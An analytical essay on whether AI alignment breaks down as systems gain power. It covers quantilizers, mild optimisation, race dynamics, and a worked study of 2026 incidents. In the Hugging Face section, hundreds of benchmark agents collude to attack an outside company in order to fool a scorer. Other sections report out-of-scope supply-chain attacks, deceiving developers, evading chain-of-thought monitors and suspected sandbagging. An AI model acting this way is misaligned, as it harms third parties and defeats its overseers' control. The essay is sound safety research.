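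Both studies measure the quality of answers, and a bad answer isn't a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study catastrophe directly in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, sufficient capability leads to catastrophe when a system pursues a fixed consequentialist objective, meaning one that scores the outcomes of actions. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, because only a very competent system can find the extreme outcomes where the objective is badly wrong. Constraining the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still yields valuable results.

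This argument is close to a proof that a power limit exists, but it applies only to an objective that stays fixed. Developers who notice a bad outcome can usually correct the objective, as they have in most known cases. The argument is worrying if they can't notice in time, or if the first bad outcome leaves nobody to correct the objective.

### Options that testing never covered

A test shows what a system does with the options it had during the test. Suppose a company trains an assistant to keep complaints low. While the assistant can only answer e-mails, its best method is to solve customers' problems, so an assistant that aims at satisfied customers behaves the same as one that aims at an empty complaints file. If the company gives both access to the complaints database, the second can delete the complaints. Its goal has not changed, and the company could not have distinguished the two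 assistants with any number of e-mail tests.

The company could have tested database access in a copy of its systems first. Testing in a copy works for many options but not for the ones that matter most. Nobody can give an AI system a real chance to take over a power grid to see whether it does. A simulated grid is a fair test only if the AI system can't distinguish it from a real one, and a more capable system is more likely to notice the difference.

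Running more copies also takes a system beyond what its developers tested, even when each copy has the same options. If a system passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time in similar conditions. That may be acceptable for one copy, but if many copies together make a million decisions a day, it could still mean nearly 3,000 failures a day. The copies may also be able to do things together that no single copy could, and trials of single copies don't test for that.

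### Human checking that falls behind

People can tolerate a faulty objective or a surprising new option if they catch the resulting mistakes. A reviewer who can check 100 actions a day sees everything a system does if it takes 100 actions a day, 10% if it takes 1,000, and 0.1% if it takes 100,000. Spot checks still reveal common faults, but at 100,000 actions a day, they will catch a fault that occurs ten times a day only about once in a hundred days.

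Hiring more reviewers allows more of an AI's work to be checked, but it doesn't help when the work is too difficult for the reviewers to judge. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems an agent faces because it is part of the world it reasons about, illustrates this with an adult trying to help a toddler. The toddler's ideas about the world are too confused for the adult to simply carry out, and the adult can get the toddler to ask for almost anything by choosing the right questions. People who supervise a much more capable AI are in the toddler's position, because the greater capability that makes the AI worth having also means they can't supervise it very well.

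Poor checking also makes reviewers' approval a less accurate measure of the system's work. If reviewers approve whatever looks right to them, and developers train on that approval, the system learns to produce work that looks right. Work that looks right usually is right when reviewers are able to judge it, but this becomes less reliable as the work gets too difficult for them.

### Self-change and successors

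Once AI systems help build the next generation, part of a system's power lies in what its successors can do. *Embedded Agency* compares the difficulties an AI faces in designing a more capable successor to those of a king with an heir. A king who can't say exactly what he wants can't ensure that his heir will pursue it, but he needs an heir who can handle situations he never imagined.

It would help if a system could prove that its successor was trustworthy, but the known methods have gaps. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning is inconsistent. An agent that trusts its future self without a reason can put off a task forever, because it can always leave the task to a later self. At the time of the survey, positive results covered only restricted kinds of agents, such as those that stop once an outcome is good enough.

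Small losses also accumulate from one generation to the next. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing its alignment on intact, the chance that it survives ten generations is about 60%. People could stop this accumulation by inspecting and repairing every generation, but the limit would then depend on how well and how quickly they can inspect.

### A worked case: the quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer, a kind of agent in which a number, q, sets the trade-off between usefulness and safety. It starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks them by how well they serve its stated goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser, which always takes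 the top-ranked action.

The guarantee takes three steps. Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it.

1. The best fraction q of actions has a total ordinary probability of q. To make the probabilities of the actions it keeps add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q.
2. So Q(a) is D(a)/q for an action it keeps and 0 for one it discards. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is.
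3. Let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that an action does. The expected harm is the sum of Q(a)h(a) over all actions, which is at most the sum of D(a)h(a), divided by q. In other words,

expected harm ≤ ordinary harm / q

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) formalizes the same reasoning, which doesn't require anyone to know which actions are harmful. Imitating the person would be safer than quantilizing, but less useful. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, quantilizing is the best of the strategies that keep expected harm within a given bound.

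Suppose the harm is a disaster that a person acting normally has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing. The table also shows what the quantilizer gains, assuming the scores of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution.

| Fraction q | Average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary action | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 1,000 |
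| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 1 (no guarantee) |

The last column gives the worst case. Suppose one of 10,000 equally likely actions is disastrous. If it has the top score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it one time in 1,000, and one with q = 0.0001 always picks it. If it ranks 5,000th, neither picks it. A designer who doesn't know where the disastrous action ranks can rely only on the worst-case bound.

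If two of these systems compete using q = 0.1 on the same ordinary actions, and the better-scoring action wins, each has an even chance. If one then halves its q to 0.05, it wins 75% of the time, because half the time the rival's action comes from the lower half of the rival's range and is certain to lose, and otherwise the odds are even. Its maximum risk rises only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The added risk seems worth taking, so the rival does the same and the odds are even again. After ten such rounds, q is below 0.0001 and neither side has any guarantee left, though each still has an even chance of winning.

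A system can also lose its guarantee even if q stays the same. Suppose the disaster results from a specific sequence of four actions, which a person would carry out once in 10,000 times. At q = 0.1, each step can become ten times as likely, so the sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 times as likely, and the bound is useless. A quantilizer that is safe enough for one decision may therefore be unsafe for four in a row. This is a small, exact example of Yudkowsky's claim, since the operators change only how long they run the system. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

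Quantilizers have had a mixed record in practice. Carey built three simple games in which the stated score differed from the designer's real aim. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned. Quantilizers beat maximisers in all three games, because the maximisers exploited the score, but in two of them quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human players. The theoretical guarantee was strongest in a pinball game, yet the method worked best on the hopping robot, where there was no guarantee. The guarantee also requires a limit on how far an action's true value can exceed its score. Building a quantilizer for serious work is harder still. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI, a rival approach, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

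### Systems built to stay limited

Yudkowsky himself accepts that the first AGIs may be safe only for limited work. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, the website where he set out much of his thinking on alignment, describes an AGI that carries out a series of orders from people, each needing only a bounded amount of effort and resources. Specifying an order to cure cancer without harming the patients is still hard, but probably easier than specifying everything people value. The system can ask its users questions before and during a task, and it doesn't need to be as powerful as possible. According to the page, this approach might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

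An AI can put enormous effort into a small task. Arbital's *Mild optimization* uses the example of an AGI told to paint one car pink. If its goal is to maximise the probability that at least one car is pink, it could keep using up resources to raise that probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 and beyond. A rule that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success doesn't solve this, because it also accepts the most extreme plan, or a plan to build a second AI that maximises. A mildly optimising AGI would paint the car without trying so hard, and without handing the job to another system that does. Quantilizers are a step towards this, because building a maximiser is rarely an ordinary action.

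The designers would also like to limit what the system can do, but Arbital's *Limited AGI* explains why that is difficult. More power is useful for almost any goal, so the designers would have to suppress the tendency to acquire it in many places. A general system also has no separate modules for thinking about cars and thinking about planes, so the designers can't simply make one weaker than the other.

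Arbital notes that a task-directed AGI tempts its users for as long as they have it, whereas an AGI that decides for itself what is good for the world tempts people mainly while they are building it. The lasting temptation is a serious weakness in a race, because the users decide how large the next task will be, and a rival's progress gives them a reason to make it larger.

Yudkowsky proposes testing such designs by asking what the system would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* treats any harmful answer as a bug, even if nobody expects the system to become that powerful. It compares this to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. Even if the planets wouldn't line up again for a century, NASA engineers would conclude that something more general was wrong with the program.

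A system with a power limit can pass this test only if it stops safely when it reaches the limit. The page suggests designing an AI to detect any new capability that its programmers haven't approved, and to pause until they approve it. A human with a pause button is a weaker safeguard because the system may gain power faster than the human can react.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human preferences, was not convinced that designers need to go this far. In a comment under the page, he considered an AI made of many parts, or a world of many AIs, in which one suddenly becomes far more powerful than the rest. He didn't expect such a large gap to open without the AI systems that design new AIs detecting it, and he thought people could say fairly precisely how small a gap was safe. Yudkowsky answered that a design which fails when one part gets too far ahead should detect this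 and shut down. Christiano's answer is adequate if progress is gradual and the monitoring systems are trustworthy, and Yudkowsky's test is meant for cases where either assumption is wrong.

### Whether there is a limit, and how sharp it is

Control may decline gradually as power grows, rather than fail suddenly at a limit. The best measurements support this. On the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues found, going 10% beyond the peak loses only 1% of the gain, and going 50% beyond it loses a quarter. A decline this gradual gives a developer time to notice and turn back. The height of the peak also changes smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer could predict it from smaller experiments.

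But a smooth average can conceal a sudden change in what a system can do. Once a system can evade the monitor that would have caught it, a slightly greater tendency to misbehave has much larger consequences. Some failures are also irreversible, and a gradual decline doesn't help developers recover from those. Quality probably declines smoothly in most tasks, while the danger depends on a small number of thresholds that are hard to detect in the averages. How close a competitor is willing to get to these thresholds depends partly on how well it can detect them.

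Alignment might instead improve with capability. A more capable reward model is a better substitute for human judgment, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models allowed higher true rewards. They also found that a larger language model did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same distance from where they began. In this experiment, at least, the limit depended on how hard the developers optimised the language model and hardly at all on its size.

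Christiano made a related argument under the page on task-directed AGI. He imagined a system that asks a person for instructions only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the person would say. He thought its mistakes would mostly be ordinary, since any system capable of doing great harm could surely predict that its user doesn't want to die. Yudkowsky replied that the user could still die even if that prediction were correct, because a search for plans that people would approve might find a fatal one that they would approve by mistake.

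The two agreed that a powerful system would understand people well, but disagreed about whether it would search for gaps between what people approve and what they want. Christiano allowed that something might go wrong if a system optimised its plans to avoid objections, but thought that such optimisation should never happen. Training a model to score well with a reward model comes uncomfortably close to it.

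Christiano also had a practical objection to task-directed AGI, which is that the system will soon be at a great disadvantage if people must take part in every important decision. People will need advice from other AI systems to make those decisions, and each of those systems will need human decisions of its own, so the human effort could grow exponentially. Christiano meant this as a criticism of Yudkowsky's design, but it also supports Yudkowsky's fear about the race, because human involvement is the slowest part of the process and developers under pressure will be glad to drop it.

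The most hopeful reply is that there is a limit, but AI can help raise it in time. In Christiano's picture, people always supervise with the help of other AI systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks automated alignment research helps a great deal, since human researchers are too few and too slow. But he adds that even if AI systems do nearly all the work, the amount of time they have at each stage still matters.

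Suppose, using invented growth rates, that a developer's system doubles in power every year, and that the limit up to which it stays aligned starts at four times its present power and rises by 60% a year. The system reaches the limit after about six years. If AI helps safety research raise the limit by 90% a year instead, the system takes 27 years to reach it. But if AI also makes the system's power triple every year, it takes only three. Raising the limit is a solution only if AI helps safety research more than it helps capability research, and a race pushes developers to favor capability research.

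*AI Safety* (2024) argues that safety measures can make things worse. In its example, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks a friend for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her makes the fall worse. Similarly, if an AI will certainly fail at some point, a safety measure that lets it become more powerful first makes the failure worse.

The argument depends heavily on certainty that the climber will fall even with chalk. Suppose we score a fall without chalk as -1, a fall with chalk as -10, and reaching the top as +100. Her friend should then give her the chalk if it gives her more than about an 8% chance of reaching the top. Also, once a fall is fatal, falling from higher up is no worse. The argument is strongest against patches like those in Yudkowsky's story of the programmers, which take the team higher without improving its chance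 of reaching the top.

Other critics doubt that anyone will let AI have so much power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, which institutions can control as they have controlled others. A bank doesn't let a new employee move a billion dollars alone, and it needn't let an AI do so either. On this view, a system's alignment might well fail above some level of power, but the system would rarely get near that level, because businesses, courts and regulators would grant it autonomy slowly and take it back after accidents.

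The comparison with other technologies is only partly encouraging. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash, but this method works only if enough people survive the accidents to learn from them. Carlsmith notes that AI companies face far weaker requirements than nuclear power or commercial flight. He would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that a system met clear safety standards. Competition would also push firms to give AI autonomy faster than they otherwise would.

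The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, agrees that institutions could keep AI bounded but thinks it will take deliberate action. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and would have developers build tools that lack at least one of the three. Under his proposal, governments would put hard caps on the computing used to train and run AI, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three. He considers the caps enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Regulators wouldn't need to know exactly how powerful a system could become before its alignment failed, only that the cap was below that point. But the more safety margin they built into the cap, the more useful work they would forbid, and the more a state could gain by ignoring it.

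## Signs of such a limit in present AI systems

A regulator who wants to cap AI power below the point where alignment fails needs to know roughly where that point is. Nobody has published a measurement of it for any system. But in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) repeatedly attacked computers outside their assignments. The best-documented cases involved capable models with hard tasks, plenty of running time and a way to reach the internet.

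These cases have three possible explanations. More power may have given the system worse aims, so that it attempts things it would not have before. Its aims may be no worse, and it may only be better able to act on them. Or the testers may have contained it poorly, by leaving a connection open or by setting a task with no permitted solution.

Anyone deciding how much to increase a system's power needs to know whether a failure came from aims that worsened with power, a bad aim that the system became more able to act on, or poor containment. If power makes aims worse, good behaviour at low power is weak evidence about behaviour at high power. If only ability grows, early tests can reveal the bad aim, provided the testers count failed attempts as well as successes. A careful developer can correct poor containment, at least while its engineers are better at closing gaps than the system is at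 finding them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data proving it had got in. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Four days later, about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets.

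OpenAI then let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought (the text a model writes to itself as it works). ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible because nobody can exploit the specified flaw. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were mostly those with impossible tasks. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

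METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early press reports had said that they were trying to steal the answers. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records. An AI system assigned these overlapping labels, and the researchers had no time to check them closely. The attack was unnecessary, because the agents had already worked out the flags and OpenAI wasn't running the check that they believed would disqualify them.

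Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Between three and six agents in the whole set considered alerting a human, but none did. There were a few refusals. One agent stayed out of the attack because it considered it malicious, and another dropped a plan to e-mail a researcher for access to data after a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering.

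Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That seems right, but it doesn't make the agents aligned. They pursued the score they were told to get, but used methods their operators would have rejected, much like a system that raises profits by falsifying the accounts.

Running many copies for a long time clearly made the outcome worse. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar capability probably could not have reached alone. The agent that founded the board had been looking for a way to cheat before it met any other agent. Alone, it would probably have failed inside its own test environment. Instead, it passed its notes to another agent with a much larger budget, which coordinated hundreds more. On this reading, the aims stayed the same throughout, and attempted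 cheating became an attack on an outside company because so many agents were involved.

But the other agents may also have changed what each one was willing to do. An agent working alone can't have "peers doing it" as a reason. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group, a few of them after considerable pressure. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have carried over a habit learned for permitted teamwork. We can't settle this from the transcripts, because they come almost entirely from agents that had found the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the agents that had found it were at most 6% of those launched, and agents with impossible tasks were probably overrepresented among them.

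Size alone doesn't explain the behaviour either. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released to the public. In its summary, OpenAI describes the internal model as highly capable but comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI called it the "highly-persistent internal model". Developers want persistence in long tasks, but it also keeps an agent going once every honest method has failed. The 95% figure doesn't measure how much worse the internal model behaved, since it also depends on how many copies of each model OpenAI launched.

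Containment was poor as well. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways as early as May and causing an outage in early July. The company then paused some evaluations, repaired a weakness and deleted the messages. New runs started on the evening of 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's response resembles Yudkowsky's story of programmers who patch a system until the warning sign disappears, because it removed the messages but not whatever led the agents to write them. Better containment might have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have looked for a way around it.

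The investigation had a weakness that will probably become common. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies, but doubted that they would have detected any. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although that would be the best evidence of the agents' aims. According to The Decoder, METR now wants companies to log such incidents and, for the worst ones, investigate the motives and how training and deployment produced them.

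### Comparing one model with the next

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of its own two weeks later. AISI reviewed 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they are far from independent observations, and the difference between the models is weaker evidence than it looks.

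AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The programmer Simon Willison thought this made attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". AISI also accepted part of the blame. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that misconfigurations had made some tasks harder and led agents to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had mostly believed the same about their own tasks, in many cases correctly.

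In September AISI published a more controlled comparison. It tested three OpenAI models in simulations with the classifiers off and counted how often each completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the permitted scope. In such an attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%.

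This is the most direct evidence that misbehaviour has grown with capability, but a completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to finish it:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

AISI's figures would follow if Sol and Astra each attempted an attack in 35% of runs, with Sol succeeding in 18% of its attempts and Astra in 83%. They would also follow if both succeeded in half of their attempts, but Sol made an attempt in 13% of runs and Astra in 58%. Astra is only more competent in the first case, but much more willing to attack in the second.

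Other results suggest that competence explains much of the gap. AISI later asked OpenAI's models to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, if Astra is that much better at the hard attacks testers request, it could also complete more of the forbidden ones without any change in its aims.

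However, Astra also did more of the other forbidden activities, such as deceiving developers with false identities and posting comments disputing accurate security reviews. These are steps toward an attack, so the higher rate suggests that Astra made more attempts, although deceiving people also takes skill.

AISI's simulation setup must also have affected the figures. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra proposed the attack after testers gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A plain refusal might have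 produced a lower figure. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions so that only the listed local systems were in scope, so vague instructions can't fully explain the attacks.

### Evidence that newer models behave better

OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never exceeded its authority, while Sol did so in 48% of cases. Both results are evidence against the idea that greater capability always makes aims worse.

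OpenAI's results can be reconciled with AISI's. The Codex tasks resemble everyday work, while AISI's scenario begins after honest attempts have failed, so a model could easily improve at the first and get worse at the second. The test modelled on the incident is harder to interpret because OpenAI already knew about that failure when it prepared Astra for release. Six days after publishing the system card, the company revised it to clarify how the test related to Astra's training, and added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. AISI's own method is good at finding repeats of past incidents, but AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure an open problem.

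Progress between models hasn't been steady either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization.

A model can also misbehave less often and still be more dangerous. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin", but that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. According to a summary by hugobowne, in *Section 4a*, this was because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it acts on misaligned intentions. If a new model misbehaves half as often, the expected harm falls only if each lapse does less than twice as much damage. The possible damage may have grown by much more than that between Sol and Astra, since only Astra could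 break into AISI's hardened network. A power limit can therefore appear even while models' aims are improving.

Alignment research done by AI is a better reason for optimism. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated all ten alignment failures they were assigned, which supports the hope that AI can raise the limit as fast as it raises power. But ten is a small sample. Even if the ten failures were typical, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence. More importantly, somebody had identified the failures beforehand, and no researcher, human or automated, can be assigned a failure that nobody has noticed. The agents on ExploitGym failed in a way that OpenAI had seen several times and still not understood.

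### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Much of what is known about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought. Developers also monitor these, usually with another model, to catch misbehaviour as it happens. This monitoring works only while the reasoning accurately reflects what the model is about to do, and it has become less reliable.

According to OpenAI figures reported by Forkast, Sol could control the content of its chain of thought as instructed in 16.1% of cases, and Astra in 60.9%. When OpenAI told the models to evade oversight, a monitor that saw only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts but fewer than 11% of Astra's. These tests measure what a model can hide when told to, so they don't show that Astra hides anything unprompted. OpenAI also says it found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text, and that Astra violates safety and security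 restrictions less often than Sol overall.

Better hiding still weakens the evidence that Astra is better aligned. Half as many flags could mean that Astra lapsed half as often, or that it lapsed just as often and the monitor caught half as large a share of the lapses. The second explanation is unlikely if Astra has no reason to hide in ordinary coding tasks, but the flags alone can't rule it out.

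The same doubt applies to tests of ability. Transformer reports that OpenAI admitted that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety-related tasks it didn't like. The published tests can neither confirm nor rule out his suspicion.

The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. He concludes from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. He also notes that monitors with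 access to both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Of the results so far, the decline in monitoring is most clearly tied to capability. It is weak evidence about whether the models' aims are getting worse, but a developer that can't tell would have to set its own limit lower or risk crossing the real one without noticing.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

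Sol and Astra differ in their training as well as their capability, so comparing them can't show what more power does to a single system. The direct test would vary only the power that operators give one unchanged model. For example, testers could run the model for one, ten and a hundred hours, trying each length with no network, a small simulated network and a large one. They would record every attempt at a forbidden action, including failed ones. They would also include one forbidden shortcut easy enough to take in every setting, because a model may not attempt an attack that it expects to fail.

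| What the testers change | If power worsens aims | If only ability grows | If containment was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time or access, with an easy shortcut always available | Attempts per hour rise | Attempts per hour stay level | Attempts per hour stay level |
| More time or access, with only difficult attacks available | Attempts and successes rise | Successes rise, and attempts may too | Little change |
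| Same power, but solvable tasks and no open connections | Attempts continue | Attempts continue, but fewer succeed | Attempts mostly stop |

The explanations can all be partly true, so real results would probably fall between the columns.

Testers would have to compare hourly rates because longer runs produce more incidents anyway. If a model has a constant 1% chance per hour of starting something forbidden, it will do so in about 10% of ten-hour runs and 63% of hundred-hour runs, with no change in its aims. If the hourly chance instead rises from 1% in the first hour to 5% in the hundredth, then running longer, or something that happened during the run, has made the model behave worse.

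Tests that vary the number of copies need a similar control, because more copies also produce more incidents. On ExploitGym, one agent's discovery brought in hundreds of others. Testers should therefore compare 1,000 copies that can't communicate with 1,000 that can. If many more of the communicating copies take the easy shortcut, communication has changed their behavior as well as their ability.

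This testing is not especially expensive by the standards of the companies involved. Testers need about 350 runs in each setting to reliably distinguish a 6% rate of misbehaviour from a 12% rate. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attack on AISI's hardened network took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At that price, each setting would cost about $150,000, and the nine settings in the example about $1.4 million. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing to study that one incident.

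AISI names models' awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results, which could be distorted in either direction. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than usual, while one that thinks the targets are fake may attack systems it would otherwise leave alone. Testers could repeat each setting at several levels of realism and see whether the rate changes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face provide one check on the simulations, since some noted in their reasoning that the company's systems were real, and very few held back.

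## Racing when safety fails above a limit

Suppose two developers take turns giving their systems more power, and each step adds a 5% chance of ruin. After ten steps, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is 0.95^10, or about 60%. After fourteen it is below half. Neither developer ever decided to accept a 40% risk. Each time, one weighed 5% against the advantage of moving ahead, and then the other moved to catch up, which erased the advantage and added to the risk. Yudkowsky's imagined officials, who keep accepting another 5% because of China, accumulate risk in the same way.

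This calculation leaves out two things that could stop the ratchet. Competitors watch each other, so if one developer stops, its rival may stop too. Research can also raise the power limit, making a step that is dangerous today safe later.

### A threshold that rises

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, include both. They ask when two firms that care only about profit will slow to a safe pace without a government making them. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The danger depends on D, the distance by which the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard rate is

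λ(D) = 0 when D ≤ 0

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) when D > 0

Here λ₀ is the jump in danger at the threshold, and φ(D) is any further danger beyond it. φ starts at zero and never falls, and each step adds no more danger than the last. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the threshold could represent the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions. We can read it as a power limit that research raises, though they don't describe it that way. The main flaw in this reading is that capability never falls in the model, while real operators can reduce a system's power by running fewer copies or withdrawing access.

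Until a disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together. They discount future profit at a rate r.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race until they reach the threshold and then follow it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until it catches up, but if they are too far above it, they keep racing. When one firm is behind, it races to draw level, which adds no danger because the danger depends only on the leader's position. The leader chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff, which may mean racing a little further before it waits. Fudenberg and Koh count a pair of strategies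 as stable if it is a Nash equilibrium from every possible position.

### When each strategy is stable

In an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. If both firms pace from the threshold, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with no danger, and each firm's future is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 times its current rate of profit. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard λ reduces their value as extra discounting would, so each firm's future is worth 1/(2 + λ) times its current rate of profit.

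A firm that slows to the threshold's speed avoids the hazard but gives up profit growth, and how much it gives up depends on its rival. If the rival keeps racing, the firm loses 1.0 of growth. If the rival slows too, the firm gets half of this back, because the rival takes less of its business. So

slowing together pays when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5

slowing alone, while ahead, pays when λ is above (1 − g)α = 1.0

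| Hazard above the threshold | Chance of disaster in one unit of racing | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0.400 | 0.286 | Pacing |

Below 0.5, no promise or threat can keep the firms at the threshold permanently, because each can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing.

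When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, the firms are in a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9, both do better if both pace, but they can get stuck racing. Suppose one firm is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows down and its rival catches up and races past the threshold, the leader gets 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. If the rival paces after catching up, the leader gets 0.370. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do once they are level.

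Firms in this region can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from it. The threat is credible because racing is stable here. But a firm that carried it out would endanger itself and everyone else along with its rival.

Above 1.0, racing forever is no longer stable. A leading firm does better by following the threshold for a while, even if its rival will never slow down, because that time is free of danger and the firm can start racing again before the rival catches up.

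The middle region is wider when firms win mostly at each other's expense. If β rises from 1 to 1.9, the lower cutoff falls to 0.05 but the upper one stays at 1.0. Almost any danger then makes both firms wish they were pacing, but the danger needed to make either slow down alone is unchanged. An agreement is most valuable in this kind of race.

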